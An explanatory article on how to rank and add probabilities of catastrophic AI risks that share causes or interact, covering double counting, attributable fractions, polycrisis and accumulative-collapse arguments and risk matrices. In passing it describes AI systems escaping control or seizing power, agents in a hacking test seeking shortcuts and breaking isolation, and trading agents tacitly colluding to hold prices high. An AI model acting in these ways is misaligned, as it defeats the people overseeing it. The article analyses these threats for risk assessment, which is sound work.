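# Comparing and combining catastrophic risks from advanced AI when the risks interact

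## What is being ranked or added up

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to several kinds of catastrophe. Terrorists might use an AI system to design a pathogen. A hostile state might use one to disable power grids and payment systems, a small group might use AI to seize power, and people might lose control of AI systems. Researchers have published probabilities for some of these outcomes, which others then have to use to advise a minister, divide a research budget or decide whether a company may release a model.

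Someone in that position usually wants to know how large the total danger is and which part of it matters most. AI risks share causes, and one catastrophe can bring on another, so adding and sorting their probabilities doesn't answer these questions as well as it would for rare, unrelated risks. A 5% risk and a 10% risk need not make 15%, and the larger one is not always the one to work on first. Even before any arithmetic, estimates can be hard to compare, because two people can both write "AI catastrophe, 10%" and mean events that hardly overlap.

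### The basic terms

A *catastrophic risk* is the possibility of harm on a global scale. Describing one requires both its severity and its probability over a stated period, although in everyday speech "risk" often means the probability alone. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or any other permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population and humanity could still recover, and existential if humanity could never regain its full potential. Their threshold is based on people affected, not people killed, so both mass unemployment and an engineered pandemic can qualify. Other writers treat existential catastrophes as the worst kind of catastrophe, which is simpler when adding up risks.

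*Total risk* is the probability that at least one of the listed catastrophes happens in the stated period. A catastrophe left off the list adds nothing to the total, however likely it is.

A *common driver* is a condition that raises several risks at once without itself being a catastrophe. The standard example is a race between AI developers, which pushes all of them to release systems before testing them properly. Grey and Segerie call such conditions "risk amplifiers" and include corporate indifference and coordination failures among them.

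*Dependence* and *interaction* are easy to confuse. Two events are dependent if learning whether one happens changes the probability of the other. Two harms interact if one causes a change in the probability or severity of the other. Two neighbouring farms may lose their harvests in the same years because the same droughts reach both. Their losses are dependent but don't interact, because neither loss affects the other. If a cyberattack shut down hospitals during a pandemic and more patients died as a result, the cyberattack and the pandemic would be interacting.

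### Which outcome, and over what period

The most familiar measure of a disaster is the number of dead, and for pandemics it serves well. It fails for some of the outcomes that worry AI researchers most. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three endpoints:

- **Human extinction**: no living member of the species remains.
- **Irreversible civilisational collapse**: people may survive, but they have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation.
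- **Permanent human disempowerment**: people may be numerous and prosperous, but they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and every realistic means of regaining it.

The death count could be zero in a world where humanity is disempowered. Ranked by deaths, a plague that killed billions would be far worse, even if the survivors rebuilt everything.

These endpoints can overlap, since a collapsed civilisation may also be a disempowered one. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore define the existential event as the occurrence of at least one of the three. Adding the three probabilities would count a future with both collapse and disempowerment twice. Multiplying the probabilities of avoiding each endpoint to get the probability of avoiding all three would also be wrong, because it assumes the endpoints are independent.

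Sienicki and Sienicki also split the existential event by the route that leads to it. Writing E for the existential event and C for a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused with the help of AI:

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C)

These two terms can safely be added because no future belongs to both. The term for futures without a catastrophe covers cases such as people slowly handing decisions over to machines and eventually finding that they cannot reverse the handover. An analyst who lists only dramatic events has set this term to zero, perhaps without noticing.

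Considering only extinction would be simpler but too narrow, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. It would leave out, for instance, a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never returns, or a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world. One remedy is to use premature extinction as a benchmark and count as existential any event that is nearly as bad or worse. Greaves acknowledges that this benchmark has a weakness, because philosophers disagree about how bad premature extinction would be. The loss is enormous for anyone who sums the welfare of everybody who will ever live, but less clearly so for someone who thinks an outcome is bad only if it is bad for particular people, or who cares far more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness. People with either of those last two views may still think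 permanent totalitarianism would be terrible, so the choice of benchmark can change how risks are ranked before anyone has estimated their probabilities.

A more practical difficulty is that observers cannot confirm permanence at the time. Greaves imagines someone speaking shortly after an AI-assisted totalitarian takeover that looks likely to last, who cannot know that it will. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about collapse, that a society's failure to recover by a given date does not prove that it never could. Nobody could therefore settle a forecast of "permanent loss of control by 2050" in 2050. To make such a forecast usable, forecasters would need to specify what must have happened by then, such as AI systems taking over functions that people try and fail to take back, and judge permanence separately.

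The period an estimate covers needs the same care. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gives the best-known table of existential risks, with probabilities for the next hundred years. A regulator may be thinking of the next five. Dividing Ord's figures by twenty to get a five-year figure would assume that the danger is spread evenly over the century, which is hard to believe of a technology that changes this quickly. Some estimates are also conditional, for example on somebody building human-level AI first. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that estimates with different conditions, horizons or definitions cannot be combined directly.

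### Causes and outcomes on the same list

The remaining choice is whether to divide the list by cause (what goes wrong) or by outcome (the harm that results).

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), an influential early paper, sorts the dangers by cause into four groups. Malicious use covers people who set out to do harm with AI. The AI race covers competitive pressures that lead companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems. Organisational risks are accidents, leaks and thefts at the institutions that build AI, and "rogue AIs" are systems that their makers cannot control. This division helps with prevention because each cause calls for different remedies, such as restricting access to dangerous models to prevent malicious use, or improving information security to prevent leaks.

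The four sources work much less well as a column of probabilities, because a single catastrophe can involve several of them. In the overview's closing discussion, Hendrycks and colleagues describe a corporate race that leads a company to spend less on information security. One of the company's systems leaks, and a malicious actor obtains it. In another of their scenarios, a race and a poor safety culture together lead researchers to mistake general progress in AI for progress in safety. Development speeds up, leaving less time to learn how to control the new models, and the company releases one that escapes control.

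The problem gets worse when a list of risks mixes causes with outcomes. Suppose two companies race to develop AI, one neglects security, intruders steal its model in a cyberattack, and nobody can control the stolen copy. If the list has separate entries for AI races, cyberattacks and loss of control, all three estimates may include this one event, and adding them would then count it three times.

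A rule that assigns every event to one main cause would prevent this, but it is hard to apply. Grey and Segerie sort risks by who or what bears primary responsibility: people who misuse AI, the AI system itself, or the wider social system that people build it into. They concede that the categories overlap, and cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks in which many don't fit into a single category.

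A list of outcomes is the better starting point for adding up risks. Causes and common drivers then belong in a separate layer, as things that make the outcomes more or less likely. Outcomes can still coincide, but the analyst can see the overlap and estimate it. If two outcomes exclude each other, as a permanent human dictatorship over the whole world and a permanent takeover by AI do, the analyst can add their probabilities.

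Ord's own table shows how much can hang on an unclear division. He puts the chance of existential catastrophe from "unaligned artificial intelligence" at about 1 in 10 over the century, and warns that any figure in the table could easily be three times too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020), the forum writer MichaelA asks which catastrophes this figure includes. The candidates are:

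- systems that do not even try to do what their operators want;
- systems that try and make catastrophic mistakes;
- systems that faithfully serve a malicious or power-hungry operator;
- systems that follow the values people profess when those are not the values they hold, or ought to hold;
- systems that do harm as a by-product, for example by destabilising nuclear strategy.

Ord's discussion concentrates on an AI system that seizes control, but he also mentions deliberate misuse and a slow slide into an AI-controlled future. His 1 in 10 estimate might cover all of these threats. It might cover only some because he thinks the others are negligible, though this is hard to square with a table that includes a risk of one in a billion. Or it might cover some and leave the rest without an estimate. If the estimate covers everything, a reader who adds a separate figure for AI misuse counts that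 risk twice; if it does not, the reader corrects an omission. The table also has an entry for "other" man-made risks that includes dystopian scenarios, and a dystopia built with AI could plausibly fall under that entry or the one for AI.

### Why shares of a catastrophe can exceed 100%

People who accept a list of outcomes still tend to ask how much of the danger is due to each cause. The question is reasonable, but the shares assigned to different causes can overlap, so they need not add up to the total risk.

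Suppose a race leads a company to leave its model unguarded, and someone dangerous steals the model and causes a catastrophe. Preventing either the race or the theft would have prevented the whole catastrophe, so 100% of it is due to each.

Epidemiologists have long dealt with this. Their *population attributable fraction* is the proportion of disease that would disappear if exposure to a risk factor fell to some other level, often zero, and all else stayed the same. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost*, a Canadian study, gives heart disease as an example. Some cases result from smoking, inactivity and poor diet in combination, and researchers attribute these cases to all three, so the fractions for one disease can add up to more than 100%. Such a total is valid because removing any one of a case's necessary causes would prevent it, but it is a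 mistake to treat the fractions as parts of a fixed sum. *The societal cost of modifiable risk factors in Singapore* converts such fractions into money and corrects for the overlap.

Shares can also add up to too much when no case has two causes. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example with two exposures that never affect the same person. One doubles the cancer rate among 20% of the population, and the other triples it among 30%. The usual formula, applied to each exposure alone, attributes about 17% of cancers to one and 37.5% to the other, or 54% together. Calculated jointly, the two exposures account for only 44%. The separate shares are too large because each calculation leaves the other exposure's extra cancers out of the total number of cancers. Two research teams could make the same mistake if each estimated the AI risk it studies as though the other team's did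 not exist.

Shares can add up to exactly 100% if one assigns them to combinations of causes. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* describes a method of this kind, based on "causal pies", sets of causes that together suffice for a case of disease. For AI, one share would go to catastrophes that need only a race, another to those that need only a theft, and a third to those that need both. However, this method gives no single number for "the race", which is usually the number people asked for.

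### Total existential risk and the assumption of equal severity

Even with a clean list of outcomes, unlike harms still have to be compared. Ord does this using *total existential risk*, the cumulative risk of an existential catastrophe from any source. He suggests that one can usually treat the importance of an existential risk as the amount it contributes to this total, which gives the risks from a pandemic, an asteroid and a hostile AI system a common unit.

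The concept depends on existential catastrophes differing much more in probability than in severity. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Total existential risk* gives the usual reason for assuming this. Permanent collapse may be somewhat better or worse than extinction, but both are incalculably worse than a future in which humanity fulfils its potential, so the differences in severity among the catastrophes seem small by comparison.

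If so, comparing risks becomes a matter of comparing probabilities. *A critique of The Precipice* illustrates this with a 1 in 6 chance of extinction from AI and a 1 in 100,000 chance from an asteroid. Eliminating the AI risk would then be worth about 17,000 times as much as eliminating the asteroid risk. The critique adds a qualification from Ord's book that when risks are strongly correlated, the more probable ones contribute disproportionately to the total. This is because a small risk then tends to strike in the same futures that a large one would have ruined anyway. Ord also says that probabilities alone cannot settle which risks deserve the most attention, because that also depends on how hard each risk is to reduce and how many people already work on it.

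The forum entry names two exceptions to equal severity. One is a "hellish" catastrophe, a future with suffering on an astronomical scale, which would be far worse than an empty future. The other concerns risks that are more likely in worlds with high potential. AI is the obvious example, because the technology that might destroy humanity's prospects might also greatly improve them. A measure of total existential risk counts only the danger, so it penalises the technology too heavily.

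*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research organisation Forethought, raises a broader objection to the assumption of equal severity. That assumption makes sense if nearly all likely futures are either close to worthless or close to the best possible. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to establish the idea of existential risk, has written that the concept is less useful if futures vary continuously between good and bad. The article's counterexample is a dictator in permanent control of a stable world regime, which could be anywhere from the worst possible world to the best, depending on what the dictator wants.

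The article also splits the value of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it, with the subscript x for taking the action and b for the baseline of doing nothing useful. The gain from the action is

(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

The first product is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making the surviving future better. In the article's thought experiment, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%, but would make the future 5% less valuable at every later time. If the ordinary future has a value of 1, extinction has a value of 0, and all other risks are ignored, the first product is 0.01 and the second is −0.05. The world government is therefore a net loss of 0.04, although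 someone who considered only existential risk would favor it.

A commenter on the forum post *Against Maxipok* replies that most events that permanently steer humanity away from the best outcomes would leave less than a tenth of the attainable value, and would therefore be existential catastrophes themselves. This may be correct, but it preserves the assumption that existential catastrophes are equally severe by counting more events as existential catastrophes. Every probability that people estimated under the narrower definition would then need to be revised upwards.

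Lists of AI risks often include both seizure of power by people and seizure of power by AI, and there is disagreement about which would be worse. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025), which Davidson calls a rough research note, leans towards the view that human takeover would be worse. Davidson argues that present AI systems behave more kindly and honestly than most people, while a person willing to take over the world is likely to be unusually ruthless and may be sadistic or vengeful. He also gives reasons on the other side. An AI takeover would suggest that attempts to give the system good values had failed, and developers may train future systems more for productivity than for kindness. In a discussion of the piece on the forum LessWrong, a commenter recalls that several people there had considered the question earlier and concluded that human takeover is probably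 better. Neither side has evidence that would settle which outcome is worse, or by how much.

If one risk is 17,000 times as likely as another, it ranks higher under almost any reasonable view of their relative severity. If it is only twice as likely, the ranking could depend on severity, so whoever ranks the two has to say how bad each outcome is thought to be and by whom. When the outcomes on a list are not equally bad, their total risk is still a meaningful probability, but it doesn't measure how much harm to expect.

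### An invented example

A small example with invented numbers makes these points easier to check. It has two catastrophes and one common driver over a single period, which can be any length.

- **A** is an AI-assisted pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity.
- **B** is permanent loss of control to AI.
- **R** is an intense race between AI developers.

| Invented figures | Probability of this condition | Probability of A | Probability of B |
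|---|---|---|---|
| With the race (R) | 50% | 8% | 16% |
| Without the race | 50% | 2% | 4% |
| Overall | | 5% | 10% |

The overall figures are averages over the two conditions. Half of 8% plus half of 2% gives 5% for A, and half of 16% plus half of 4% gives 10% for B. A and B are independent once we know whether there is a race, so they don't interact in this example.

They are still dependent. Suppose we learn only that the pandemic has happened. Pandemics are four times as likely with a race as without one, so the probability of a race rises from 50% to 80%. This raises the probability of B from 10% to 13.6%, although the pandemic did nothing to cause a loss of control.

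R has a probability of 50% but does not belong in the sum, because a race is not itself a catastrophe. The total risk is the probability of A, B or both, about 14.3%. If the race is a cause and not just a sign of something else, removing it would lower A from 5% to 2% and B from 10% to 4%, so 60% of each risk is due to the race. Every case of B also requires a system that its developers failed to make controllable, so 100% of B is due to that failure. These two shares of B add up to 160%, and both are correct because the same case can depend on both causes.

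B is twice as probable as A, but which is more severe depends on the measure. A ranks higher by immediate deaths, with roughly 800 million, while B might kill nobody. Humanity could recover from A, however, so B ranks higher by permanent loss.

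## Finding which risks affect one another

In the invented example, the pandemic and the loss of control share a driver, the race between developers, and neither affects the other. Before calculating anything, an assessor with a real list of risks has to decide whether each pair is linked in either of these ways. Overlooking a link has the same effect on the result as judging that there isn't one.

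An assessor can look for links between risks without estimating probabilities. The assessor asks how one harm could cause, worsen or prevent another, and describes the mechanism in enough detail for others to dispute it.

### Five kinds of link

- **A shared cause.** Many hospitals use diagnostic software built on the same AI model, and a flaw in the model harms patients in all of them. No hospital's mistakes cause another's.
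- **One harm makes another more likely.** Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, gives the example of AI-assisted cyberattacks that make it harder to keep weapons knowledge secret, after which more groups can build the weapons.
- **One harm makes another worse.** A city loses power, and residents who have seen too many AI-generated fakes ignore genuine emergency instructions. Disinformation did not cause the blackout, but more people die in it.
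- **One harm weakens the defences against another.** Frequent cyberattacks keep a government's security specialists so busy that they miss the signs of a planned biological attack.
- **One harm makes another less likely.** A serious accident with an AI system leads governments to regulate the whole industry more strictly.

Weakened defences also make other harms more likely or worse. They are worth listing separately because the same specialists, hospitals and regulators protect people against many dangers, so one risk that weakens them can raise half the risks on a list.

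The effect of preventing one harm on the likelihood of another depends on how the two are linked. Preventing the first makes the second less likely if the first causes the second, but not if they only share a cause.

One risk can also affect another in several ways, some raising the second risk and others lowering it. A large cyberattack might expose weapons knowledge and also persuade laboratories to improve their security. It is better to record each mechanism separately than to mark the two risks as "related", because that label omits the information needed later to decide whether the first risk raises or lowers the second.

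Some risks affect one another through a harm that isn't on the assessor's list. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) describes mass unemployment from automation as a first-order effect and the political instability that follows as a second-order effect, and says researchers often neglect second-order effects. An assessor who lists only pandemics, cyberattacks and loss of control may leave out unemployment, and so miss one way AI could make all three harder to deal with.

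### How several harms could become one catastrophe

Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that links like these could turn several lesser harms into an existential catastrophe. He calls this a *polycrisis* and divides the argument into three claims.

The first claim is that AI will cause several distinct harms. Bales discusses seven: cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, the spread of dangerous weapons, accidents, unemployment or lower wages, and the concentration of wealth and power. The claim requires only that enough of them happen. He admits that what counts as one harm is partly a matter of convenience, since one could count Monday's disinformation and Tuesday's as separate harms. This affects any count of the links between harms, because splitting one harm in two creates new pairs to check even though the harms themselves haven't changed.

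According to the second claim, these harms will do much more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone. Bales mentions a few links between particular pairs, such as inequality that alienates people and leaves them more open to disinformation. He relies mainly on a more general mechanism, in which some harms reduce society's capacity to respond to all the others. He gives four ways this could happen:

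- **The social contract breaks down.** Unemployment and inequality push people to compete for a place in the elite. Those who fail may try to overthrow it, with support from a resentful public, and the conflict weakens the state. Bales takes this account from Peter Turchin and from Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson.
- **Institutions run out of capacity.** At the peaks of the Covid pandemic, the British health system had little room for anything else. A series of disasters can also wear people down until they stop trying, which researchers call disaster fatigue.
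- **Elites fail to act.** Rich people can pay for private hospitals and gated communities. They notice less of the harm and have less reason to stop it, although they hold much of the power to do so.
- **People cannot agree on the facts.** Disinformation and rapid change leave the public misinformed and distrustful, so it is harder to reach a consensus on what the problem is.

These effects can form loops. Disinformation might damage the economy and put people out of work, and the unemployed might then become more receptive to disinformation.

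The third claim is that the combined harm could be large enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Bales describes three routes:

- **Extreme concentration of power.** A few people, companies or states get most of the benefits of AI and use surveillance and autonomous weapons to keep their position. The institutions that might have stopped them are too weak.
- **Gradual loss of control.** Organisations that hand decisions to AI outcompete those that don't, until AI systems make most of the decisions that shape society. Many of these systems serve narrow interests or pursue measurable targets such as economic output at the expense of human wellbeing, and people find that they cannot take the decisions back.
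- **Takeover by AI.** Systems that seek power would find it easier to seize in a society already in crisis. They might hold much of it from the start, and people would be slower to notice the danger and agree on a response.

These routes overlap, since both concentrated power and a gradual loss of control would make a takeover easier.

Bales assumes that no single actor will dominate the world in the coming decades, that change will be slow enough for people to keep up with the help of AI tools, and that nobody will build AI agents with insatiable goals. He also assumes that AI will quickly become more capable and more widespread. These assumptions describe only the starting point, and a polycrisis could later overturn them, for instance by giving one group control of everything. But the argument depends on them, so it does not cover a future in which AI transforms society within days.

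The second claim is the easiest to challenge, and Bales gives the best counterexample himself. He concedes in a footnote that a dramatic accident might encourage careful regulation, which could reduce other harms from AI. He leaves this possibility out, along with AI that improves cyber defence, detects disinformation or helps governments work better, because he wants to study how things could go badly wrong. He therefore assumes, without trying to show, that the harmful links outweigh the protective ones. An assessor who put numbers on all the links in his article would probably overestimate the total risk.

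A partial answer is that an accident leads to regulation only if governments are still able to regulate, and the four mechanisms would erode that ability. Bales reasons similarly about takeover. He says a polycrisis might make people more wary of AI, but he doubts that this would make up for their reduced capacity to act.

Another difficulty is that Bales's mechanisms mostly weaken the state, while a dictatorship equipped with AI would be unusually strong. He replies that state capacity may fall in some countries and rise in others, or that a weak state may suffer a coup and then become a strong authoritarian one. Both futures are possible, but they differ, so an assessor would need to describe them separately.

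Bales does not estimate the probability of a polycrisis. He compares his approach to the way NASA studies possible failures of a space mission, where a failure only has to be plausible enough to justify investigating it. His conclusion therefore can't be listed beside Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for unaligned AI. It is more useful as a source of links between risks to check, especially those that work by affecting society's ability to respond.

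### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how a catastrophe could unfold over time. The *decisive* hypothesis is that a superintelligent system, one that far exceeds human abilities, could cause an abrupt, large-scale catastrophe. The familiar example is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that is told to make paperclips and uses up the whole world to do it. The *accumulative* hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions could gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

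In the decisive hypothesis, a catastrophe has one source, whose influence quickly reaches every important system. The accumulative hypothesis instead involves many sources, each affecting a limited part of the economy, politics or the military, and the damage builds up as these parts affect one another.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario called the "perfect storm", set in 2040. By then, convincing fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, and criminals use household devices to attack essential services. Both democratic and authoritarian governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Civilisation survives these problems, but then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable financial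 markets collapse, and riots follow. People distrust official information too much to cooperate, errors in AI systems spread through healthcare and communications, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

An ordinary list of risks would be a poor description of this future. It might show the cyberattack as the sole cause of the catastrophe, although the same attack on a healthier society might have caused only a few terrible weeks. It might leave out the conditions that made the attack so destructive, because each of them looks survivable. Kasirzadeh thinks this omission is more likely because researchers who study social harms and those who study existential risks use separate methods and seldom connect their results.

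The scenario is a thought experiment, and its figures are not forecasts. Kasirzadeh explains in some detail how a blackout could lead to unrest and war, but says much less about why, in the last step, people could never rebuild.

Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that earlier civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid became a global emergency. But Covid's spread doesn't show that every region would fail to recover from such a shock. The second objection is that nobody could track so many small disruptions and their combined effects. She replies that a simpler model would hide real complexity, so researchers should look for warning signs and simulate how the disruptions interact.

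A third, more serious objection to the idea of accumulation is that societies repair themselves between shocks and sometimes come out better prepared. Kasirzadeh does not answer this directly, but her diagram of an accumulative catastrophe allows for temporary recoveries within a worsening trend, and she argues that accumulated damage reduces a system's capacity to correct itself. Whether damage accumulates depends on how quickly societies recover compared with how often shocks arrive. If recovery takes two years, little damage builds up from a serious shock every ten years, but a shock every year would hit a society still recovering from the last one.

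Bales's mechanisms give reason to expect slower recovery, because exhausted institutions and people worn down by disasters repair things less well. Regulation after an accident would have the opposite effect. Neither author measures these effects, and Kasirzadeh says it remains uncertain how the feedback loops would interact. An assessor can at least record how long each weakening is likely to last. A cyberattack that disables hospitals for a week makes a pandemic worse only if the two overlap, whereas a loss of public trust could last for decades.

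### Checking combinations systematically

A scenario contains only the links its author thought of. The alternative is to list the risks and go through the combinations. Chin's paper examines six catastrophic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. Six risks form only 15 pairs, which a small group could discuss in a day.

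The number of combinations to check grows quickly as the list of risks gets longer. A list of n risks has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, so 20 risks give 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. At ten minutes each, the pairs would take about four working days and the triples nearly five weeks. Combinations of all sizes number more than a million. Each pair also needs checking in both directions.

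Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, offer a procedure for keeping such a search manageable. Probabilistic risk assessment is a method that engineers use for nuclear power stations and spacecraft, in which they trace the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimate how likely each is. The adapted version starts with a list of "aspects" of an AI system, which fall into four categories:

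- capabilities, such as planning;
- knowledge of particular fields, such as biochemistry;
- affordances, meaning the access and surroundings that let the system act, such as an internet connection;
- the areas of life where harm could occur.

Assessors first examine each aspect by itself. In the more thorough versions of the procedure, they then work through a table called the Aspect Interaction Matrix, which pairs each aspect with the others. For each pair, they ask whether the two aspects together could enable a new kind of harm, amplify an existing risk or change its character. When they find an interaction, they write a new scenario explaining how it works and estimate the scenario's severity and likelihood. The framework later converts these estimates into a risk level.

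Wisakanto and colleagues suggest looking for three-way combinations among threats that people already know about or can imagine, rather than checking every triple. One of their examples combines advanced logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a computer system. Together these could allow an AI system to plan sophisticated attacks that would be impossible if any of the three were missing, so checking pairs would not reveal the danger. Starting from known threats saves a lot of time, but it will miss triples that nobody has yet imagined.

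The matrix is designed for a single AI system. To compare catastrophes, an assessor could use the same layout with outcomes and common drivers in the rows and columns. For the invented example it might look like this, with each cell giving the possible effect of the row on the column:

| Invented example | A: pandemic | B: loss of control | R: race |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: pandemic** | | Might occupy people who supervise AI systems | Might slow the race by closing laboratories |
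| **B: loss of control** | An uncontrolled system might release a pathogen | | Might end the race |
| **R: race** | Raises the probability from 2% to 8% | Raises the probability from 4% to 16% | |

The earlier calculation used only the bottom row of the matrix and treated the other four cells as empty. Filling in the matrix replaces that assumption with four specific questions that an expert on pandemics or AI supervision could answer.

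Wisakanto and colleagues also trace how a harm spreads once it has started. Assessors divide each scenario into steps, from a feature of the AI system to damage in the world, and describe how the risk changes between steps using named mechanisms called *propagation operators*. For example, a medical AI system might be slightly biased against one group of patients. As more doctors use it, its small errors add up ("accrual"). Other hospitals adopt similar models, so the same group receives worse care in many places ("correlation"). Medical practice then adapts to relying on these systems ("entrainment"), and by this stage the technical flaw has become a public health problem.

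In another of their examples, careless developers use AI to write code, and self-replicating programs begin to exploit its weaknesses. The same weaknesses appear across critical infrastructure, another example of correlation. The police cannot see what is happening, and coordinated attacks eventually damage the economy. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest using recurring operators such as correlation to find dependencies between scenarios. For instance, if hospitals and power companies rely on the same few AI models, a single flaw could affect both.

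Assessors can trace a scenario forward from a capability to the harms it might lead to, or backward from a harm to what it would require. Large-scale manipulation of the public, for example, would require an AI system that can model people's psychology, which depends on sophisticated reasoning and knowledge of human behaviour. If two harms have the same requirement, the assessor has found a shared cause that might not have been obvious from the harms themselves.

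A matrix makes it harder to skip a pair of risks, but recognising a link still depends on what the assessors know. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that ready-made categories and examples may keep people from thinking of unusual risks, and that judgements about how harm spreads through society are especially subjective. Experts who reviewed the framework liked its structure, but the accompanying workbook was only in initial user testing when the paper appeared, so there was little evidence on whether it helps assessors find more real links than they would in an informal discussion.

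### Links between AI systems

Most of the links described so far pass through people and institutions. AI systems can also affect one another directly, and this may produce behaviour that none of them would show alone. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov looked for risks of this kind in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, a December 2025 study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS.

The researchers began with an existing classification of emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of a whole system that comes from the interaction of its parts. They focused mainly on feedback between the parts and the whole. A system with both reinforcing and restraining feedback tends to stabilise, while one with only reinforcing feedback can grow out of control, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Training language models on internet text that includes other models' mistakes could create such a loop, because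 the new models' output would add more mistakes to the internet. People who correct the errors provide the restraining feedback.

The researchers also surveyed published work for examples and built two detailed scenarios from recent research. The first is an electricity network in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) trade and manage power. The agents could make prices swing wildly by reacting in the same way, or they could learn to keep prices high without explicitly agreeing to. In the second, which concerns social welfare, norms that develop among AI agents could amount to an unofficial system for scoring citizens.

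Darius and colleagues call this approach exploratory. Constructed scenarios can show that a link between risks is conceivable, but not how often it would occur. Some of the risks have experimental support. The study cites an experiment in which opposing echo chambers formed on a small social network populated entirely by AI agents, even though no algorithm recommended posts.

Their attention to feedback is also useful for a list of catastrophes. An assessor who has drawn the links can look for loops and check whether anything restrains them. As Bales describes it, the loop between disinformation and unemployment has only reinforcing links, so it deserves early attention. Regulation that follows accidents is a restraining link, and a model that left it out would make the world look less stable than it is.

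Links between risks in one field do not always hold in another. Darius and colleagues compare a computer virus attack on an electricity network with one on a gas network. Both networks might fail, but gas would remain in the pipes, so the consequences would differ.

A single event can also involve several kinds of link. Suppose a company tests the hacking skills of many AI agents at once and tries to keep them isolated from one another.

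The test is a shared cause because it gives all the agents a similar reason to look for shortcuts. If the isolation fails, one agent's discoveries can help the others, which weakens a defence. Testing a single agent could reveal its hacking skill, but not what the agents would do together.

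## Combining probabilities and losses when risks are linked

How a link between two risks changes the total depends on how likely both catastrophes are to happen in the same future. It also depends on whether the assessor wants to know the chance of at least one catastrophe or the expected harm, because the two are calculated differently.

### The chance of at least one catastrophe

Imagine 10,000 equally likely futures. In the invented example, 500 of them contain the pandemic (A) and 1,000 contain the permanent loss of control to AI (B). Adding these gives 1,500, but the sum counts every future with both catastrophes twice. Subtracting those futures once corrects it:

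P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Here "A or B" includes the futures with both.

We can't work out from the separate probabilities how many futures contain both catastrophes. If none do, 1,500 futures contain a catastrophe and the total risk is 15%. If every pandemic comes with a loss of control, 500 futures contain both, only 1,000 contain any catastrophe, and the total risk is 10%. Mathematicians call these limits the *Fréchet bounds*. Whatever the dependence between two risks, the chance of at least one is no lower than the larger probability and no higher than the sum (or 100%, if the sum is more than that).

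| Invented figures, with A at 5% and B at 10% | Chance of both | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| A and B never happen together | 0% | 15% |
| A and B are independent | 0.5% | 14.5% |
| A and B share a driver, the race | 0.68% | 14.32% |
| A never happens without B | 5% | 10% |

Sometimes an assessor needs only the bounds. A regulator who would accept any total below 20% doesn't have to study how these two risks depend on each other, because the total can't exceed 15% however they are linked.

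Longer lists of risks leave more room for error. With ten risks of 5% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, and would be about 40% if the risks were independent. The subtraction also takes more work. With three risks, one adds the three probabilities, subtracts the probability of each pair happening together, and then adds back the probability of all three, because the subtraction has removed the futures in which all three happen. It is usually easier to work out the chance that no catastrophe happens and subtract that from 100%.

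### Risks with a shared cause

The 0.68% figure comes from counting futures with and without the race separately. Of the 5,000 futures with a race, 400 have a pandemic, 800 have a loss of control and 64 have both. Of the 5,000 without one, 100 have a pandemic, 200 have a loss of control and 4 have both. In total, 68 of the 10,000 futures have both, compared with 50 if the two were independent.

The race concentrates the catastrophes in the same half of the futures, so they coincide more often and slightly more futures have no catastrophe. If the probability of each catastrophe is held fixed, a shared cause therefore makes it less likely that at least one happens and more likely that more than one does.

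In this example the total falls only from 14.5% to 14.32%, while the chance of both rises by more than a third. The effect on the total is larger with more risks. Suppose the race raised each of ten risks from 2% to 8%, so that each still had an overall probability of 5%. The chance of at least one would fall from 40.1% under independence to 37.4%, and the chance of three or more would rise from 1.15% to 2.05%. Ignoring the shared cause therefore does little harm to an estimate of the total, but it would mislead someone planning for several disasters at once.

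All this assumes that the separate probabilities are correct. An assessor who had never considered the race might have estimated A at 2% and B at 4%, for a total of 5.92%. Learning that a race is certain would raise the total to 22.72%, and learning that a race has a 50% chance would raise the total to 14.32%, the average of 5.92% and 22.72%. Discovering a common driver can therefore raise the total a lot, because it shows the original estimates were too low.

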